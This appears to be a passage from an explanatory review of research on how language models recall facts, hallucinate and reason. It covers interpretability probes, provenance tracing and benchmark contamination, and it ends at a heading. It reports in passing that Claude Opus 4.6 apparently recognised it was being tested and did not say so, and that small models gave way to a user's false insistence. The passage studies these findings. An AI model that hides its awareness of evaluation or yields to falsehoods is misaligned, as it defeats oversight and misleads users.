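For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification. Many answers were accurate throughout. In a handful of cases, a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which someone who asked only once could not have noticed. One model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

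Answers can change from one day to the next for reasons other than guessing. The developer may have updated the model, or a web search may have found a new page. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its fact checks and again afterwards. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one corrected itself when asked again. Such a change can mean the model found better support, so the disagreement is no reason to distrust the second answer.

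Other answers did not improve. Two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false claim about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Errors may therefore be more common in this trial than in everyday use.

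Checking an answer by repeating the question is safer in a new conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took facts that small models had stated correctly in two different wordings and had a simulated user insist on a false alternative. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the falsehood in 96 per cent of cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55 per cent. The researchers later asked the Llama model the original question again in 46 cases where it had accepted the falsehood. It answered 16 correctly with the whole conversation in its context, but 42 when the earlier exchange contained only the question and a neutral reply. The other models tested showed no clear difference between the two conditions. For the Llama model at least, a repeated answer in the same conversation may only reflect what the user said earlier.

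## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can examine its internal states as well as its answers. A token's *internal state* is a long list of numbers that each layer of the model updates as it processes text. If these numbers differed reliably between recalling, reasoning and guessing, researchers could use them to tell which one produced an answer, even when the wording gave no hint.

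### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a model typically completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the process in three steps:

1. **Enriching the subject.** The early layers add information about Obama to the internal states of the tokens in his name.
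2. **Passing it forward.** In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "of", where the model has to predict the next word.
3. **Reading out the attribute.** The upper layers extract the birthplace from the information that has arrived and raise the probability of "Honolulu".

Researchers test these steps by interfering with them. For example, they block attention from the last token to Obama's name. If the prediction changes a lot, the model was relying on the name; if it barely changes, the rest of the sentence was enough.

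No step checks the answer against anything. A false association could therefore follow the same path as a fact.

### Two kinds of false answer

Suppose a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". If it has learned almost nothing about her, it is just supplying a plausible city. This is an *unassociated hallucination*, a false answer that relies little on anything learned about the subject. If the model says that Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably drawing on the many texts that mention him and Chicago together. This is an *associated hallucination*, a false answer driven by a strong learned link to the subject.

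Cheang and colleagues contrast the Chicago error with a statement they treat as a correct use of the same link, that Obama studied in Chicago. But he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so their example is also an error of association.

Those sentences were only illustrations. For the experiment, the researchers gave two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and compared the model's probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$). They measured the change with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

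$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose only two cities are possible. If the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.9 with Obama's name visible and 0.1 with it blocked, the divergence is about 0.37. If Portland's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when Brenda Johnston's name is blocked, the divergence is about 0.002.

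Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table shows how many answers of each kind the models gave, and how the proportions for Llama varied with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, all subjects | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
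| Mistral-7B-v0.3, all subjects | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |
| Llama-3-8B, least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations made up about 1 per cent of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects and 29 per cent on the most popular. Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so these errors may be more common in everyday use than in the whole dataset.

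The cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Some correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers, so an "unassociated" answer relies on the name less than a typical correct answer does but may still rely on it to some extent.

Inside Llama, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. One comparison measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal states at the last token of different questions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers, it was about 0.9 for all questions. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, because information about each person had reached the last token and made its state distinctive. Among unassociated hallucinations, it was still about 0.5. With little information about the person,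 the model's state seems to depend mostly on the sentence, such as "The name of the father of … is", which is the same for everyone.

Some of this resemblance results from the method, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention to the name. They acknowledge this and also ran tests that did not use attention. When they directly corrupted the internal states of the name or the last token, correct answers and associated hallucinations again changed in similar ways, while unassociated hallucinations changed much less.

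### What truth probes measure

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity. To build a "truth" probe, they collect answers, label them correct or incorrect, and fit weights that predict the label from the internal state $h$. A simple version is

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be truth.

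Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, then tested them on 200 new examples of each. They also tried detectors that don't need access to internal states. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
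| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every method detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly, and the pattern was the same for Mistral. In one analysis that varied the detection threshold, a detector set to 0.5 caught 87 per cent of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60 per cent and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of correct answers.

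Page views alone scored 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations, although they contain no information about the model's answer. The best probe scored only 0.06 higher. Much of its apparent ability to detect falsehoods could therefore come from recognising obscure people.

An overall score can hide this weakness. When one detector faces a mixture of errors, its AUROC is the weighted average of its scores on each kind. In Llama's answers, 84 per cent of errors were unassociated. A probe that scored 0.93 on those and did no better than chance on the rest would still score

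$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.5 \approx 0.86$$

The truth detector could not distinguish Obama's real birthplace from a false one, even though a developer might reasonably take its score of 0.86 as evidence that it works well.

The same problem affects attempts to train models to abstain. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse a question that had led to an associated hallucination than one it had got right. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused 33 per cent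 of new questions that had led to them.

Cheang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to several earlier studies that were more optimistic about truth probes, including *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025), which found signals of correctness in models' internal states. But their own figures are partly consistent with that view. The probe at the last token, which follows a method from Orgad and colleagues, scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. That is clearly better than chance, so the internal state must contain something that separates some of these errors from facts. Page views and answer probability were not clearly better than chance.

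It is less clear that this something is truth. If Llama is right more often about fathers than about birth dates, for instance, a probe could do better than chance by recognising the type of question. But a weak result doesn't prove that the information is absent, because another layer, a larger training set or a different classifier might reveal it. The models Simhi and colleagues tested gave confident wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly in other settings. In such cases the right answer is in the parameters, and a better probe might detect that it conflicts with the output.

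For now, the evidence supports using probes to find answers backed by little learned information. A reassuring probe score is much weaker evidence that an answer is true, especially for famous subjects. The experiment tested only two fairly small models on short factual completions without written reasoning, so the figures may not hold for long answers or recent reasoning models.

### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

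Other researchers have looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers at all. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few patterns drawn from a large set. People can often label these patterns, or *features*, by looking at the text that activates them.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* and found features that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. One, for example, detects known athletes. By changing the activity of these features, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects, or invent details about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. The features therefore have a causal effect on the model's behaviour.

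Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, whose name the model did not recognise. The model wrote "Pickleball" when it was continuing a document, but when it was answering as an assistant, it apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him.

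The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the model answers as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress it, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess.

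This arrangement can fail if a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The model declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

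A model that recognises Karpathy's name has probably learned something about him, but it may not have learned the titles of his papers. This could help explain why associated hallucinations are more common for popular subjects. It also suggests a risk in training models to abstain on obscure names, since they may learn to respond to how familiar the name is instead of checking whether they have learned the particular fact.

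A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a case where a small model, Gemma 2 2B, was familiar with an entity but wrong about it. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering its entity features still worked as usual. The features seem to operate on whatever the model has learned, including falsehoods.

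The mechanism in Claude is only partly understood. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features much more than they normally vary, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present the successes. The Karpathy case shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how many hallucinations have the same cause.

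### How a small network learns an analogy

The behavioural tests of analogy did not show how models reached their answers. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this under controlled conditions in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* by training very small transformers on invented facts.

In the standard set-up, there were two groups of ten entities. Every entity had a labelled relation to every other member of its group, and the pattern of relations was the same in both groups, much as the sun and planets match a nucleus and electrons. The training data contained three kinds of fact:

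- **Single relations**, such as "A1 is related by r5 to A2".
- **Two-step relations**, such as going from A1 to A2 and then to A3.
- **Pairings between the groups**, such as "the counterpart of A1 is B1", with a special symbol, $f$, for "counterpart".

The researchers withheld a tenth of the two-step relations and a tenth of the pairings. A model could infer a missing two-step relation by combining two facts it had seen. It had to infer a missing pairing by finding the entity with the same role in the other group.

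The models learned in a fixed order, first memorising their training data, then combining relations, and only later inferring missing counterparts. The last ability was also the most fragile. It never appeared when there were only 100 kinds of relation, presumably because the entities' roles were too hard to tell apart. In some settings, models acquired it and later lost it. Making the model wider helped up to a point and then made analogies harder to learn, whereas the ability to combine relations improved steadily with size.

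Only one of the ten pairings was withheld, so a model could in principle find the missing counterpart by elimination. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because elimination would work just as well with few kinds of relation, and the models failed in that case.

Inside the successful models, counterparts had moved closer together. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with a quantity called *Dirichlet energy*:

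$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as counterparts get closer. Once the two groups had lined up, the model could find the counterpart $e_t$ of an entity $e_s$ by adding a fixed step:

$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

If A1 is at the point (1, 3), A2 is at (2, 5) and $f$ is the step (4, 0), their counterparts are at (5, 3) and (6, 5). The parallelogram for word analogies uses the same idea, but here the researchers observed it in the network that gave the answers.

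They then gave a similar puzzle to the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. All the facts were in the prompt, so the models could not have memorised the answer in training. In the later layers, counterparts moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed a similar pattern. Training produced the alignment in the small networks, but in these larger models it developed from layer to layer as they processed a single prompt.

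This is promising evidence that a network can represent a shared structure, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of it is correlational. They did not show that disrupting the alignment in Gemma would make the model fail. The puzzles also include a statement that an analogy exists, and their counterparts match almost perfectly. Real analogies usually match only in part, as pipes and roads do, and performance fell when the researchers introduced mismatches.

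### Finding a relation and applying it

A model may solve an analogy in ordinary language without using the comparison. It could complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" by associating *1984* with George Orwell. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded any analogy that a model could solve from "*1984* is to" alone or without the words "Jane Austen". They also required the model to name both novelists when asked directly, so that missing knowledge could not explain a failure. They then examined 500 solved and 500 failed analogies for each of three open models.

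To find out what the models represented, the researchers copied internal states into a different prompt that led the same model to describe them in words. The middle and upper layers contained information about the individual items, such as Austen and *1984*, whether or not the model solved the puzzle. Information about the relation, "author of", was much scarcer when the model failed.

Two interventions helped to separate finding the relation from applying it. In the first, Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in a failed puzzle with a pair from a solved puzzle that had the same relation. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the failures, depending on the model. In the second, for the remaining failures, they copied the model's internal state at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves of the puzzle. This corrected 26 to 38 per cent of those.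 Together, the interventions corrected 50 to 62 per cent of all the failures tested.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models often have trouble applying a relation even when they have identified it, whereas people mostly find this easy. GPT-4, by contrast, had difficulty identifying the distance between letters, so the obstacle may differ from task to task. For the second intervention, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one, and some of the improvement could come from that choice.

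The researchers also studied stories with a similar structure but different subject matter. For each source story, a model had to choose between an analogous story and a distractor that shared more nouns with the source. They looked for pairs of words whose internal representations were each other's closest match across two stories. When a model chose correctly, the source had more of these mutual matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the distractor often had more matches.

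This resembles the alignment that Gentner's theory describes in people. Probes in layers 20 to 30 also separated analogous stories from distractors, with 83 per cent average accuracy, but this result is harder to interpret because the distractors always shared more nouns with the source. A probe that detected only shared vocabulary could do well by choosing the story with less of it. The word matches are better evidence because the analogous story had more of them despite sharing fewer nouns.

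### What a probe can find and a model can't report

Even if a probe can read an analogy from a model's internal state, the model may not use that information when it answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with prompts on two tasks. One task was to identify short stories that illustrated the same proverb. The other was to identify phrases with a parallel form in Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, such as "satiety might thirst" and "health might be wounded" (in translation).

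The researchers scored each method by how high it ranked the true matches, where 1 is a perfect score. The first two rows give results for small Llama 3 models.

| Method | Stories with the same proverb | Parallel phrases in sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of a Llama model's internal state | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting a Llama model | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.90–0.91 |
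| Distance between phrases only | Not tested | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as a sign that the Llama models encode rhetorical structure but can't use it to follow an instruction. The last row gives strong reason to doubt this. A method that looked only at distance beat every probe, since parallel phrases usually stand close together. The probes may also have relied on position, because internal states can carry information about it. But the researchers shuffled the phrases in the prompts to remove clues about position.

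The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models had recognised the parallels and failed to report them. In the story task, which avoids the problem of distance, probing revealed no more than prompting did. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the stories, but the researchers had no access to their internal states, so the study can't show how they reached their answers.

### Recall and reasoning in the same answer

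A model can answer some questions by either recall or reasoning, and it may do both at once. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

They traced which features influenced each other on the way to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers then tested this route by changing one part at a time:

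- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.
- When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last change works like an altered-problem test inside the model. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain "Sacramento", so the model must have been using the intermediate step. But the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside it, so the original answer can't be attributed to recall or reasoning alone. Even the two-step route depends on recall, since the model had to retrieve both the state and its capital.

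The results for medical questions were less clear. In one, a young woman had a severe headache, confusion, fever and a stiff neck, and the model, asked for one further symptom to ask about, chose a rash. Features for a stiff neck had activated features for meningitis, which promoted "rash", so the model seems to have used a possible diagnosis to choose the symptom. In another, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared possible diagnoses or relied on looser associations.

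These case studies reveal more than an exam score can, but they are slow to produce and cover only part of what the model does. Researchers study a simplified copy of the model, which leaves some of the model's activity unexplained and doesn't show why attention moves information between particular tokens. Interventions in the real model make a proposed route more credible, but they don't rule out other routes that the researchers missed.

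### How far developers trust these tools

Developers have changed their goals because whole mechanisms are hard to trace. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now prioritizes work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

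Internal evidence is becoming more valuable, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more of what led to an answer. This trend doesn't make the tools for examining a model's internals more accurate.

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an internal state into a written description and another copy to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model had apparently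 recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so.

A language model writes the descriptions, and the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. A description could therefore include a plausible claim that the internal state doesn't support, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

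## Tracing an answer's origin and checking its support

Searching a model's training text is another way to investigate where an answer came from. If a sentence in the answer also appears in that text, the model may have learned it there. A match doesn't make the sentence true, so checking the answer's support is a separate task.

### Searching trillions of tokens

A few developers publish their training text, so anyone can search it. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe a tool that highlights the parts of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training text, and shows the documents that contain them. For one model, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses a *suffix array*, an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the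 text that follows each position.

Suppose the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat". The index would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

To look up "on the rug", the software starts in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase and repeats with the remaining half. It ends up between entries 3 and 4. The full phrase is absent, but the longest match for its beginning must be in one of those two entries. Here it is "on the", from entry 3. Each step halves the list, so searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about $\log_2(4.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42$ steps. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine behind the tool, reports counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average.

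OLMoTrace runs this search from every token in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by relevance. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds.

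*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates the method with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The matching fragments include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". These fragments can come from different documents, so a model could combine accurate fragments about two singers into a false biography in which every fragment has a match.

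Exact matching also misses text that the model learned in a different form. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short pieces that appear in many documents. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

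A match with the training text doesn't necessarily mean that the model copied it. Olmo correctly solved a competition problem that involved choosing 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found the full step $\binom{10}{4} = 210$ in the model's post-training text. But a model that did the calculation itself could easily write the same line.

### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*:

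$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\text{document})$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter increases. $L$ is the model's prediction error on the document, and $H$ measures how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters change.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and increasing it raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 2 and lowers the error on the document at a rate of 3. If $H$ is 6, then $I = -2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times (-3) = 1$. Training on the document increases the parameter, and a score of 1 means that this raises the answer's log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

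Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's models. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as $(7 - 4) \times 7$ or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they ranked 5 million pieces of pretraining text by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

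| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found answers to intermediate steps in documents outside the top 500, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the sample. The highly ranked documents often explained the method. For the slope questions, the formula $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next.

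Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied learned procedures rather than retrieving answers. The study is good evidence against verbatim recall, but its documents and questions concerned the same kinds of mathematics. The models were therefore using problem templates, which is pattern recognition. The study doesn't test whether they can transfer a structure from one subject to another.

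The main weakness is the sample. Ranking the full pretraining text for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers used only 2.5 billion tokens. The rest could include highly influential documents that contain the answers. The researchers think this unlikely for such simple sums, because the relevant answers they found had little influence. The estimates also ignore fine-tuning and treat attention as fixed. In a separate check, removing the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so the scores do reflect some real influence.

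### Training on invented events

A real fact may reach a model through thousands of documents, which makes its source hard to isolate. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used invented events instead. They had GPT-4o outline the events, write news articles, blog posts and other documents about them, and then write questions. They also had GPT-4o try to answer each question without the documents, and tested models only on the questions it couldn't answer.

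They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent ordinary web text. The models never saw the questions in training, but their scores on multiple-choice versions of them rose. Training on web text alone did not raise the scores.

Even with this much control over the training text, a correct answer did not prove that a model had recalled the fact. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues withheld a third of the invented events from training, scores on questions about those events rose almost as much as scores on questions about the events used in training. The models could not have memorised the withheld events. They may have learned what sort of names and outcomes GPT-4o tends to invent, or the events may have overlapped more than the researchers intended.

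The experiment also distinguished memorising a text verbatim from memorising its facts. Models trained on the structured outlines, which list the facts plainly, soon fitted those outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Models trained on varied documents about the same events improved more.

### Asking a model to restore a hidden option

Most commercial developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of it in a model's behaviour. They especially want to know whether a model has already seen the tests used to grade it. (For open collections, a direct search is possible, and Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the results of such searches.)

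In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one wrong option in a multiple-choice question, told the model the right answer and asked it to fill in the missing option. A knowledgeable model can work out the right answer, but the test writer largely chooses the exact wording of a wrong one. One question asked which threat to the United States was not a "nonstate actor". The answer was China, and ChatGPT restored the hidden option, "Drug traffickers".

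On MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, ChatGPT restored 52 per cent of the hidden options exactly and GPT-4 57 per cent. Mistral-7B restored 1 per cent and Llama 2 13B none. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on the test, it restored nearly all the hidden options.

A low score doesn't prove that a model never saw the test. Deng and colleagues found that several open models kept giving the right answer instead of the missing wrong one, possibly only because they misunderstood the task. A model can also score high without having seen the test if the missing option is easy to guess. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. The researchers removed questions whose options closely resembled each other, but some questions with guessable options probably remained.

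Testing a model on new questions measures how many hidden options it can restore by guessing. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) gave the hidden-option test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models restored a few options in questions the researchers had just created, but substantially more in older public tests. This difference is better evidence of exposure to the older tests than the raw score, which includes correct guesses.

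In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 513 MMLU questions, and five of them restored between 13 and 21 per cent of the options exactly. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, restored none exactly but 77 per cent partly. It answered only 29 per cent of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A strong reasoning model should do far better, so the software probably misread its output. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5 per cent of questions show signs of memorisation, also counts cases where a model restored a missing word in the question itself, which readers can often infer from the rest of the sentence.

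Other tests look for different signs that a model has trained on a benchmark. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, found that some models, given only an MMLU question, wrote out its original options. GPT-4o scored 88.0 per cent on MMLU and 73.4 per cent on the researchers' new test, but they had deliberately chosen harder questions, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation. Another method compares the probability a model gives to a test's questions in their published order with the probability it gives them in shuffled orders. A model that never trained on the test should not consistently give the published order a higher probability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), which uses this method, reports little evidence that four public models had strong exposure to the tests it examined.

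### How much exposure changes a score

A model may have seen a test question without learning anything useful from it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure directly, using programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary private fact, so nobody could work it out from the task alone. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and then tested both versions on all the tasks.

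The models scored about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, on tasks whose facts they hadn't seen, and 28 to 36 per cent on tasks whose facts they had seen. Each record appeared 32 times in the training text, yet the models usually failed to use it. The size of the gain depends on Singh's training setup and doesn't carry over to commercial models. Still, the result shows why finding a question in the training text is not enough to dismiss a correct answer as recall.

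The gain also remained, at between 2.8 and 10.3 percentage points, when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. In altered-problem tests, then, a score that holds up after rewording may still come partly from exposure. Djiré and colleagues, for example, found low sensitivity to altered prompts on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of software faults long suspected of leaking into training data. The models may have generalised from these collections, as the team suggests, but the low sensitivity doesn't rule out exposure.

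### False matches and true answers with no match

Olmo once generated the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found those words in the training text. Users can often follow a match to the original web page and judge it themselves. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it, and note that some web sources are unreliable. A search for the quotation about insanity would probably return many pages that credit it to Einstein.

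| Training text | Supported answer | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the claim | The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. | Einstein made the remark about insanity. |
| Lacks the claim | 4,817 − 352 = 4,465, if nobody has published that sum. | A guessed birthday for a little-known person. |

If a search finds nothing, we can't tell whether the answer is an invention or a sound inference, such as a prediction about a newly opened road. We have to check the reasoning or look at the road.

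### Checking sources, code and the world

Suppose a chatbot states that a bridge opened in 1932 and links to a local history page. A reader should first check that the page exists, since models sometimes invent references. The page must also give 1932 as the year the bridge opened, not the year construction began. Finally, the reader needs to know where the page got its date. A newspaper report from the opening day is good evidence, but another website may have copied a mistake. Pages crediting Einstein with the quotation exist and do name him as its source, but they would fail this last check because they lack good evidence for the claim.

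A source linked to an answer may not have influenced it. Many systems search first and put the documents they find into the prompt, where they can shape what the model writes. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished. The timing doesn't affect how well a source supports the answer, because a newspaper report found afterwards is just as good evidence that the bridge opened in 1932.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a model's program is correct. In Singh's tasks, a wrong choice could still produce the right result on up to 75 per cent of the test cases. At that rate, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases would all miss the fault is $0.75^n$, which is 32 per cent for 4 cases and 1 per cent for 16. Tests written by the same model are weaker evidence, because the program and its tests may both contain the same misunderstanding.

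Checking a claim about the physical world may require an experiment. An engineer could test the brine-filled car coating by applying it to a panel and scratching it, and the result would be equally valid however the model arrived at the idea.

### A proof that a computer can check

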